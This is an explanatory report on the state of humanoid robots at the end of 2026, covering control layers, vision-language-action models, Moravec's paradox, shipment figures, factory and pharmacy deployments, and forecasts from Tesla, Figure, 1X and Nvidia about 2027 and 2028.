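# Humanoid robots in 2027 and 2028: the forecasts, and the gap between digital AI and physical skill

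## What a humanoid robot is and what a forecast about one claims

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and hands, and usually two legs. Some manufacturers also make wheeled humanoids, which have the same upper body on wheels. Homes, factories and tools fit the human body, so a robot with that shape could in principle do many kinds of manual work without changes to the workplace. By late 2026, AI systems had proved long-standing conjectures and were writing most of the code at leading AI laboratories, but no humanoid did the range of manual work that an ordinary adult does. Company leaders and researchers disagree about how much this will change in 2027 and 2028. They disagree partly about the robots themselves and partly because their forecasts use similar words for different events.

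The word "humanoid" has no agreed definition. In *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, a survey of the field, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) start from a robot with a torso, two arms and two legs, but allow variants with simple hands or wheeled legs. A study group at the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, declined to define the term because any strict definition would exclude useful machines, while a loose one would include almost any robot with a human-like feature (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*).

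### The body

Electric motors move the joints, usually through gears, because a motor spins fast with little force and gears trade speed for force. Motors, gears and batteries are heavy. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that mobile robots of the time weighed hundreds of pounds, about a third of it in lead-acid batteries. He expected lithium batteries, stronger magnets and composite materials to allow a robot of roughly human size, weight, strength and endurance. He was right about size and weight. The average humanoid in 2025 stood 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, by Prather and Keller's figures. Endurance has been harder to achieve. Gu and colleagues compare the energy that walkers spend per unit of distance and body weight, and put current humanoids above 0.7 and people at 0.2, so a humanoid uses more than three and a half times as much energy as a person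 of the same weight to walk the same distance.

A second difficulty is that a humanoid on two legs stays upright only by making constant small corrections. If the power fails, the robot, which weighs 60 kg or more, falls on whatever is beneath it. A wheeled base stays upright without power because the robot's weight rests inside the area enclosed by the wheels.

Hands vary more than any other part of a robot. A basic gripper has two parallel fingers that open and close. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's control of a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2. A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move, and a human hand has roughly two dozen. But the number of joints is a poor measure of what a hand can do. Roboticists use "manipulation" to mean changing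 the position or state of objects with a robot's hands or grippers, and "dexterity" to mean skilled manipulation that depends on fine control of contact, force and finger movement.

A humanoid has cameras in its head and sensors in its joints that measure their angles. Some newer models also have touch sensors. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the American manufacturer Figure reports fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams, and cameras in the palms for when the hand blocks the view from the head. A computer in the body processes the sensor data. Larger AI models do not fit on that computer and must run in a data centre, which adds delay and makes the robot dependent on its network connection.

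### The layers of control

When a person asks a humanoid to put a cup on a shelf, a planner, usually a large AI model, splits the request into steps: walk to the table, pick up the cup, carry it to the shelf, set it down. Each step is then handled by a policy, a program or trained network that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Here the policy takes in the current step, the camera images and the joint angles, and outputs target positions for the arms, fingers and legs. A fast lower-level controller drives the motors towards those targets and keeps the robot from falling over. It has to adjust continually because lifting an object shifts the robot's balance and moving its feet changes what its arms can reach.

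In Helix 02, Figure's 2026 control system, the policy sets new joint targets 200 times a second and the balance controller runs 1,000 times a second, while the planner runs much more slowly. Other companies divide the work differently, and some merge layers. Developers use layers because of speed. When Figure introduced the system's predecessor, *Helix*, it said that models that understand images and language are general but slow, whereas movement policies are fast but narrow.

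One layer can improve without the others. *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) tested a humanoid on 15 routes with obstacles, using six different planners to direct the same movement policy. The robot completed one route with the weakest planner and 14 with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The test was small and covered only walking around obstacles, where a good choice of route can make up for a modest movement policy. Still, the result shows how progress in general AI can reach robots quickly through the planner. It gives no reason to expect a similar gain in tasks where robots fail because they can't control their fingers well enough.

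### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers make one by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it on robot data to output movements. Google researchers built the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023 with 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

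To move the cup, the model takes a camera image and the words "put the cup on the shelf" and produces a short string of numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" as an example of RT-2's output. The numbers 128, 91 and 241 are the coordinates the gripper should move to, and others in the string set its rotation. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the model produces another string. This cycle repeats several times a second, moving the gripper to the cup, then up, across and onto the shelf. If somebody nudges the cup halfway through, the next image shows its new position and the next numbers can correct for it.

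How fast the cycle runs limits what the robot can do. RT-2's largest version gave one to three commands a second, which Williams calls far too slow for many demanding tasks. General-purpose models can now also specify gripper positions directly, but as of October 2026 Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements.

### How a robot learns

Teleoperation is the remote control of a robot by a person. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares it to operating a puppet. Companies use it to record demonstrations that a policy then learns to imitate, to rescue stuck robots, and sometimes to stage performances. A video of a humanoid at work is therefore weak evidence of autonomy until the maker says whether a person was controlling it. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary*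 (2021) defines a robot as having some degree of autonomy, meaning an ability to do its tasks from its own sensing without human intervention, and classifies a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" instead.

Simulation replaces the physical robot with a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. In the simulation, a policy learns by trial and error, with a score for each attempt. It can practice much faster than a real robot could, and fall more often than a real robot would survive. Figure trained Helix 02's balance controller entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. The controller learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. During training, engineers randomly varied the simulated conditions so that the controller would tolerate differences between the model and the real world, which roboticists call the sim-to-real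 gap. The gap matters more for some skills than others. In September 2025, Goldberg said that simulation worked well for running and acrobatics but did not seem to work for useful tasks with the hands.

Buyers of a general-purpose robot would be paying for generalisation, which means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot that shelves one mug in one laboratory kitchen may fail with a wine glass, or with the same mug under different lighting. Recognising a new target is a different kind of generalisation from handling an object that needs a new grip, though the two are easy to confuse. Understanding AI gives the example of asking the RT-2 model to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The model can recognise the singer from its language and image training, but carrying a can across a table is an ordinary movement. Quick retraining is not generalisation,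 because somebody still has to collect new examples. Parada reports that one Google DeepMind model typically needs fewer than 200 to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between strong digital AI and clumsy machines predates both chatbots and modern humanoids. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but hard or even impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He based this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, on experience from the early 1970s, when researchers connected reasoning programs to cameras and robot arms. Earlier programs had reasoned about as well as college freshmen, but the ones controlling robot arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

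His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it and find it hard. They overlook their skill at movement because everyone has it.

Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill is hard to automate if it evolved long ago and if doing it better also brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Age isn't enough, because basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that the human genome holds far too little information to store the brain's learned connections, so evolution must have refined the way the brain learns, along with eyes and other supporting hardware. In December 2024 he expected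 AI to automate mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, rejects the rule altogether. He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers focus on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and ignore the many that are easy for both (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting share prices), so the pattern may only reflect which tasks they chose. As a counterexample, he cites computer vision, which was a standard case of a skill machines could not master until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013.

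AI has since confirmed the half of Moravec's paradox about reasoning, most clearly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The half about perception and movement has held up less consistently. Machines now recognise objects well, and humanoids walk and turn somersaults. Moravec's description still fits hands best, though examples of what robot hands cannot do go out of date quickly. Goldberg said in September 2025 that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. Figure has since released videos of a humanoid unscrewing a bottle cap and taking a single pill from an organiser, but did not include success rates.

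Moravec's paradox also ranks skills by how hard they are for machines without predicting when machines will master them. Moravec expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, once a computer could do a billion operations a second, a speed computers passed long ago.

### Five milestones

Forecasts about humanoids refer to at least five different events. The table lists each event and the facts that would show whether it has happened. In the table, "intervention" means any time a person must help, reset or take over a robot meant to work alone.

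| Milestone | What has to happen | Facts that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots built | A factory completes a stated number of humanoids | Production counts |
| Robots sold | Customers buy them | Deliveries, and which machines the count includes |
| Paid work without a remote operator | A customer pays for work that the robot does with nobody steering | Contracts, hours worked, interventions |
| Human-level output in one job | The robot matches an ordinary worker in one job over whole shifts | Output per hour, errors and interventions, beside a worker's |
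| Human-level output across many jobs | The same kind of robot does so in many different jobs | The same measures in many workplaces, plus the training each job needed |

Tesla's plan for its Optimus humanoid is the closest any manufacturer comes to the claim "a million robots in 2027". EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that the Fremont factory has a target capacity of one million units a year. Running at that rate for the whole quarter, the factory would build 250,000 robots before the end of 2027, and new lines seldom start at full speed. Gunn's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (2026) reports the bank JPMorgan's forecast of 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids from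 American factories by 2030. Both the plan and the forecast are about how many robots are built, so they can be checked by counting factory output. That count would not show what the robots do after they leave the factory.

The claim that a robot will be able to do your job in 2027 needs other evidence. Helix 02 has unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions, which Figure says involved no human help. The run is an advance in autonomy, but it reaches none of the last three milestones, because no customer paid for it and it covered one task in one kitchen. To show that a robot can do a kitchen porter's job, for example, an employer would have to compare it with a porter over many shifts on plates cleaned per hour, breakages and how often someone had to step in. Those shifts would have to include the pans, spills and blocked sinks that come with the work. A success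 rate (the share of attempts that meet a stated test) would help only if it were reported with the task, the number of attempts and the time each took.

Sales figures also depend on which machines are counted. The research firm Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, but only 6,000 were full-size machines with what it calls embodied intelligence (EconoTimes, *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031*, 2026). The larger total includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Prather and Keller list two market forecasts for 2032, one of $2 billion and one of $77 billion, and their study group found no market estimate believable.

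The milestones could arrive in a different order from the one in the table. A few dozen prototypes could match human workers at one warehouse task while production is still tiny. A factory could also build a million humanoids for research, entertainment and display before any of them can do work worth a porter's wage.

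## What humanoid robots do at the end of 2026

The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids between January and September 2026. In the first half of the year, over 60% of shipments were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and fewer than one in five went to factories and warehouses. The best-documented working robots each do one task, such as sorting brackets or loading metal parts, and the companies involved seldom publish enough information to compare the robots with human workers.

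### Shipments and manufacturers

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to a Russian news agency's summary of Counterpoint's figures, ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). That brings the total for the first three quarters to about 38,000. Counterpoint forecasts over 50,000 for the year. Manufacturers would reach 50,000 by shipping another 12,000 in the fourth quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third.

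The three largest suppliers are all Chinese. AgiBot had 28.8% of third-quarter shipments, Unitree 26.1% and UBTech 19.8%, while Booster Robotics and Galbot had about 5% each. AgiBot's share fell from over 43% in the first half, mainly because its competitors grew faster. AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half and roughly 4,600 in the third quarter, while UBTech shipped about 1,000 in the first half and about 3,200 in the third quarter.

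Other firms' totals differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's count of 22,000, a worldwide count of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Frost & Sullivan's broad count of 36,000 is nearly twice the lowest figure. Both it and Counterpoint's count include small humanoids, so size alone can't explain the gap between them. Estimates for 2025 also vary, from Omdia's "more than 13,000", cited by Fortune (2026), to 18,000 in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). All of these firms agree that the market is growing very fast, but a difference of a few thousand robots between two of their reports may only reflect which firm counted them.

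AgiBot said it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Omdia credits it with over 5,000 shipments in 2025, and Counterpoint's figures imply about 14,300 in the first nine months of 2026. Together, these estimates come to more than 19,000, close to AgiBot's total, but the analysts may have relied on the company's own reports.

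American companies feature in many of the boldest forecasts but make very few of the robots. Chinese manufacturers made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Omdia's figures for 2025 put Figure's and Tesla's shipments at no more than a few hundred robots each.

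### What buyers use them for

Counterpoint's first-half report groups entertainment and performance with data production and research, which together made up more than 60% of shipments, or more than 13,000 robots. Service and guidance, which includes shop work and reception, made up about 19% (about 4,200). Manufacturing made up 13% (about 2,900), and warehousing and logistics 5% (about 1,100). Together, factories and warehouses received roughly 4,000 humanoids in six months.

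Much of the entertainment demand comes from China's rental market, where companies hire out small robots such as AgiBot's X2 for shows. Unitree's G1 sells mainly to laboratories and universities. "Data production" means recording demonstrations, often by teleoperation, to train other robots. Leju Robotics, which shipped 650 humanoids in the first half, has supplied several data-production centres. A robot there may sort or fold objects all day to produce recordings, and a person may be steering its arms. These purchases depend on a belief that robots will become useful later, so they are poor evidence of current usefulness.

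For the same six months, Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. That fits Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" covers much of what Counterpoint calls entertainment, such as a robot rented for a shop opening. IDC's figures for 2025 are closer to Counterpoint's, with performances, education, data collection and guided tours making up more than 85% of deployments.

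Factories spend more per robot, probably because they buy larger and more expensive models than entertainers do. *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, by Counterpoint Research, puts manufacturing at 17% of the industry's revenue in 2025, compared with 26% for entertainment and 22% for data production. Manufacturing's share of robots shipped was only 13% in the first half of 2026, even after rising.

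Third-quarter growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Robots in theme parks may be attractions more than workers. At Chimelong Spaceship Park in Zhuhai, for example, an AgiBot humanoid demonstrates the tea ceremony. UBTech's jump in shipments may instead reflect factory demand, because its customers are concentrated in car and electronics manufacturing and it has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. Without a breakdown of UBTech's sales by customer, it is hard to tell how many of the new robots are on production lines.

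### Robots at work

Companies supply most of the published results from working humanoids, and they choose what to measure. BMW Group describes a deployment at its own American plant. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) covers a trial at Mercedes-Benz, and All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* covers the electronics company Xiaomi. The least certain figures in the table are those for a Siemens factory, which come from Claw Times, a news site that repeats the companies' claims. Only one result, the speed of Galbot's pharmacy robot, comes from an outside observer, a reporter for Understanding AI (2026) who watched the robot in a Chinese warehouse in May 2026.

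| Robot, place and date | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW, Spartanburg, 2025 | Picks up sheet-metal parts and positions them for welding | Ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday, over ten months |
| Galbot robot, pharmacy warehouse in China, May 2026 | Takes boxes from a shelf and puts them in a chute for couriers | About 40 seconds an item |
| HMND 01, Siemens factory, 2026 | Moves parts and materials | 60 moves an hour, over 90% success, more than eight hours of uptime |
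| Xiaomi humanoids, Xiaomi's own factory, July 2026 | Assembly | 98% success |
| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz, Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, November 2026 | Picks metal brackets from bulk bins and places them in containers in the order the line needs | 96% success |

In the Mercedes-Benz trial, Apptronik's Apollo 2 ran two Google DeepMind models. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5, the vision-language-action model (VLA) introduced by Parada (2026), moved the arms and hands. Apollo 2 worked autonomously on production lines in Hungary and Germany, but the companies call the trial a proof of concept. They did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or how fast the line moved.

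A success rate measured over few attempts is imprecise. A robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 scores 96%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the score is the same and the plausible range narrows to about 95% to 97%.

The meaning of 96% also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each bracket is an attempt and errors are independent, a container of ten brackets would be free of errors about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If each full container is an attempt, the robot's accuracy per bracket is much higher. Either way, somebody has to find and correct the errors before they reach the assembly line, and their time adds to the robot's cost.

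Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of more training had improved the model considerably and that performance fell only slightly on the real line, as 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. The model's results on other tasks were much more uneven. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three of the scores: 93% at closing a toolbox lid, 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush. The earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0%. That is fast progress, but a factory could not use a robot for sweeping if it fails about half the time.

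Xiaomi's results show a similar contrast between one practised job and a broad range of tasks. Its humanoids reached 98% in assembly, and the company emphasises that their rates stayed stable over longer periods. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model it released separately, scored 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of varied household tasks. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but the second is more relevant to a buyer who wants one robot for many jobs.

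**Galbot's pharmacies.** At 40 seconds an item, the warehouse robot would handle 90 items an hour if it worked continuously. Galbot told Understanding AI that its newer installations are twice as fast, which would raise that to 180 items an hour. Staff had to train the robot on every new product, though the company said this took only five minutes. A pharmacy suits a slow robot fairly well because the boxes are rigid, the shelves don't move, and if orders arrive only every few minutes, a faster robot would spend most of its time waiting.

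Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Galbot said it had pharmacy robots in nearly 100 stores across more than ten Chinese cities. Few other humanoid deployments cover so many sites. Galbot shipped over 1,100 robots in the first half of the year, so most of them are doing something else unless the stores average more than five each.

**BMW.** Figure's robot worked long shifts at the Spartanburg plant in what BMW calls a pilot. BMW says the robot "supported the production of" more than 30,000 cars, but that number is the plant's output, which also depended on human workers and conventional machines, so it does not measure the robot's productivity. The deployment is good evidence that a humanoid can keep doing one task for months on a real production line. BMW has since brought a wheeled humanoid called AEON to its Leipzig plant, where it delivers materials to the line.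 AEON weighs 60 kg and moves at up to 2.5 metres a second. BMW also plans to try humanoids in battery assembly at Leipzig.

Counterpoint reports that groups of AgiBot's G2 robots are on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car components. Galbot announced successful tests at the battery manufacturer CATL in March 2026. The American company Agility Robotics also has humanoids working for customers, but keeps them in enclosures away from people.

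Understanding AI, drawing on the robotics researcher Chris Paxton, notes that a substantial share of humanoid deployments fall into four groups: picking and placing rigid or nearly rigid objects, turning packages the right way round, packing boxes and folding clothes. Companies look for jobs that vary too much for conventional automation but not too much for current AI. An ordinary industrial arm is the better choice when parts always arrive in exactly the same position, while current robots fail too often when parts are tangled, soft or unfamiliar in shape. The number of useful robots depends on how many jobs fall between these limits, and each installation still tends to need a lot of set-up and training.

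### Speed beside a human worker

Few of these deployments have published figures for a human worker doing the same task, so the clearest comparison comes from household chores. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympics", a list of 15 manipulation tasks such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. An eight-year-old would find most of them trivial. Three and a half months later, the American startup Physical Intelligence announced that its robot had done ten of them, which was faster progress than Holson had expected. But the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks and succeeded in only 52% of attempts, Understanding AI reports.

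A robot that is slow and often fails gets even less done than its speed alone suggests. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and leaves no mess, a robot that takes four times as long as a person and succeeds about half the time finishes one task for every eight the person finishes. At the same success rate, a robot that takes ten times as long finishes one for every 19. Those results are about a year old and came from tasks chosen to be hard for robots. They are a better guide to how a robot copes with ordinary chores after modest training, which is closer to what a household would want, than to how a humanoid performs after months on one factory job.

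Recent gains in speed vary just as much. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks 20–30% faster than its predecessor. A robot that takes four times as long as a person would need between five and eight successive improvements of that size to catch up. Galbot says it doubled its robot's speed at a single pharmacy task. Engineers who concentrate on one job can remove pauses and shorten movements in ways that don't transfer to the next job.

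A robot working at half a person's speed can match the person's eight-hour output in 16 hours, but only if it can run that long with little supervision. At Siemens's 60 moves an hour, a 90% success rate would mean about six failures an hour, or one every ten minutes. If each failure needs a person, somebody has to stay nearby for the whole shift.

### Why athletic feats say little about work

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, about 0.7 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds. In February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed spins and backflips alongside people at China's televised Spring Festival Gala. A year earlier, robots at the same gala walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs.

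Running is physically demanding for a robot but comparatively simple to predict, because engineers can measure the robot's weight and joints and the push of a hard, flat surface in advance. Brian Machado, the chief executive of Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything." Objects that a robot handles are harder to predict. A pillow collapses when fingers close on it, a bag of crisps crumples and slides, and a glass of water has to stay level. The robot must choose its next movement while the object is still responding to the last one. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said that people, himself included, are poor judges of which robot feats are impressive, since picking up a Coke can is harder than acrobatics.

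A sprint also leaves out most of what makes work hard, because it lasts nine seconds, needs no hands and follows a known course. Robots in a race don't always steer themselves, either. More than 100 teams entered Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, and some robots ran faster than people, but IDC reports that only 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation.

Athletic performances show that motors have become more powerful and that balance control has improved, and a working humanoid on legs needs both. Teleoperated performances also show what the hardware can do. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024, people were apparently controlling them remotely. The robots' hands and arms were good enough for simple bar work, but their software was not good enough to do it without human control.

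### Position on the five milestones

The industry has passed the first two milestones by building and selling tens of thousands of robots. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million). Unitree, which also sells four-legged robots, made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of the year. A million humanoids a year would be about 20 times Counterpoint's forecast for 2026.

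Humanoid robots have probably begun doing paid work without a remote operator in a few narrow jobs. The most likely examples are in Galbot's pharmacies and Agility's enclosed work areas. This is uncertain because the results above include hardly any counts of interventions, and a company could call a robot autonomous whether it needs help twice a shift or every ten minutes. The Mercedes-Benz trial reported autonomous work, but it was a proof of concept, so it is not clear evidence of paid work.

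Home use is further behind. The company 1X aimed to place its legged humanoid in homes by the end of 2026, but excluded families with young children from the test programme. Understanding AI expected the first home deployments to be very limited, with some relying heavily on teleoperation.

None of the results in the table demonstrates human-level output in one job, because none includes the full comparison that this milestone requires. The robots at BMW and Siemens come closest in shift length, and those at Xiaomi and Mercedes-Benz come closest in success rate. A single employer could produce the full comparison within weeks, so its absence may reflect what companies choose to publish as much as what their robots can do.

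Human-level output across many jobs is much further away. In January 2026, Holson published a second, harder list of tasks that most adults can do, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announcement of a robot that could do any of them.

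## The case for useful humanoids at scale by 2028

The case for useful humanoids at scale by 2028 combines two expectations. Elon Musk expects Tesla to be making a useful humanoid in large numbers around the end of 2027, and some AI forecasters expect AI to be replacing the best human researchers by about the same time. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. General-purpose AI models can now direct a robot's body, so engineers no longer have to program each job separately.
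2. Workable machines exist. Their bodies and hands are good enough for some paid work and need refinement more than invention.
3. Companies are already fitting out factories, so production can rise quickly once the robots are worth buying.
4. AI will soon do research by itself, and will remove the remaining obstacles in months instead of years.

Robot makers argue mainly from the first three premises, and AI forecasters supply the fourth. Musk comes closest to holding all four. He told Tesla's shareholders in December 2026 that superintelligence combined with humanoid robots was the only path he could foresee to a good future, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). But Tesla's schedule for its robot relies on thousands of machines practicing and does not depend on AI researchers.

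Even if the first three premises are all true, the result could be only a large number of robots doing narrow jobs, such as sorting brackets. Going from there to human-level output across many jobs within two years would require much faster progress than there has been so far, and only the fourth premise gives a reason to expect that.

### What Nvidia, Figure and 1X have forecast

The best-known proponent of the first premise is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips and simulation software to robot developers. At the CES trade show in January 2025 he said that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner, and a year later he said it had arrived. Both statements leave out what a robot should be able to do, so neither can be checked. He was more specific in March 2025, when he said that wide use of humanoids in factories was a few years away,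 not five, which allows any date before March 2030. The best support for the first premise comes from more recent tests in which general-purpose models direct robots. In one, GPT-6 Astra guided a humanoid along 14 of 15 obstacle routes.

Figure's forecasts are about production. Its founder, Brett Adcock, said in January 2025 that he saw a path to 100,000 robots over the following four years. In March 2025 the company announced a factory, BotQ, whose first line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. At that rate the line would make 48,000 in four years, so Adcock's forecast assumed more lines. Figure shipped a few hundred robots at most in 2025.

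1X has made the boldest promise about home robots. In October 2025 it began taking orders for its $20,000 Neo humanoid, with the first deliveries due in 2026. It said a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it didn't know. That December, 1X agreed to make up to 10,000 robots available between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT. The 10,000 is a maximum, so nobody has committed to buying that many. And because a remote operator can guide it, a Neo can be delivered and even be useful without working on its own.

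### Tesla's production and its unsolved problems

Tesla's schedule is more detailed. On 21 October 2026, the company announced early production of its Optimus humanoid at Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X. Musk said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line designed for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, and would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

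Output so far is a small fraction of that. 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's quarterly results left the entry for Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for production, orders or sales. The best available numbers come from the technology news site The Information, which reported in September that Tesla had gone from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and that managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

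Tesla keeps most of these robots for internal testing, training and data collection, according to Lambert's (2026) account of that report in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. The ones that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla plans to sell a different version, which has to meet stricter standards of durability and reliability.

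On the October call Musk listed what Tesla still had to solve, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, sets out the three main problems:

- **Hands.** A Tesla engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts of the hardware. Musk explained that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and that a robot cannot heal as human skin does.
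- **Durability.** Musk wants to be sure that the robot does not wear out after a month of use. The custom gears are a particular concern.
- **AI.** Tesla is still working through problems with the design of its AI models. It also has no large fleet of robots gathering data, whereas its cars do this for its driving software.

Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027, which is also when Tesla plans to start delivering robots to other companies. The first customers would use them for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or need to run around the clock. If the hands aren't durable enough until December 2027, Tesla will begin deliveries before it has run the finished design for a year or corrected the faults that customers find.

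### The Optimus Academy

Tesla plans to address the shortage of data by building 10,000 to 20,000 robots and having them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Training starts with data from people. The robots then practise repeatedly in simulation and in the real world, and Tesla uses the results to improve the policy that controls them. Tesla also plans to start fitting the robots with its AI5 chip in about April 2027. It says the chip has about ten times the computing power of the current AI4.

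If Tesla builds 1,000 robots a week, the rate managers hoped to reach by the end of 2026, it would need 10 to 20 weeks to build enough for the academy. At 400 a week, it would need 25 to 50 weeks. If production goes well, the academy could be full by the middle of 2027, which would leave about six months of practice at full size before the first deliveries. Tesla could also build 20,000 robots in that time without selling any.

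The plan is partly circular, because practice on this scale needs durable hands, and The Information described the current ones as fragile. But even if hands kept breaking at the academy, Tesla's engineers would learn which parts fail first.

### Tesla's earlier targets and the December restatement

Musk has given dates for Optimus before. In July 2024 he wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026) reports that in January 2025 he forecast 10,000 robots for that year, and that a year later he admitted no Optimus was doing useful work in a factory. In *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, techyes gives a lower target of 5,000 robots for 2025 and considers it unlikely that Tesla met it. The market researcher Omdia put Tesla's 2025 shipments at no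 more than a few hundred.

| Date of statement | Target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Useful robots at Tesla in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | Missed |
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| January 2026 | First production line starts before the end of 2026 | Met in October |
| January 2026 | Sales to the public in 2027 | Open |
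| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | A useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Open |

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk kept to the dates he had given in October. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he expected "a very useful robot" at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and thought Optimus could reach homes in about a year. He also predicted that Optimus would eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue. It brings in none yet, and Tesla has not announced a price or opened orders.

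The forecast about homes is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. According to 凤凰网科技, industrial customers come first and homes follow gradually as output grows. 易 also concluded from the October call that nobody should expect large sales in 2027. These statements are consistent with a few robots in selected homes by the end of 2027, but not with a product that any household can buy. As of December, durable hands and reliable moving parts were still the main difficulty, according to *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台* (量子位, 2026).

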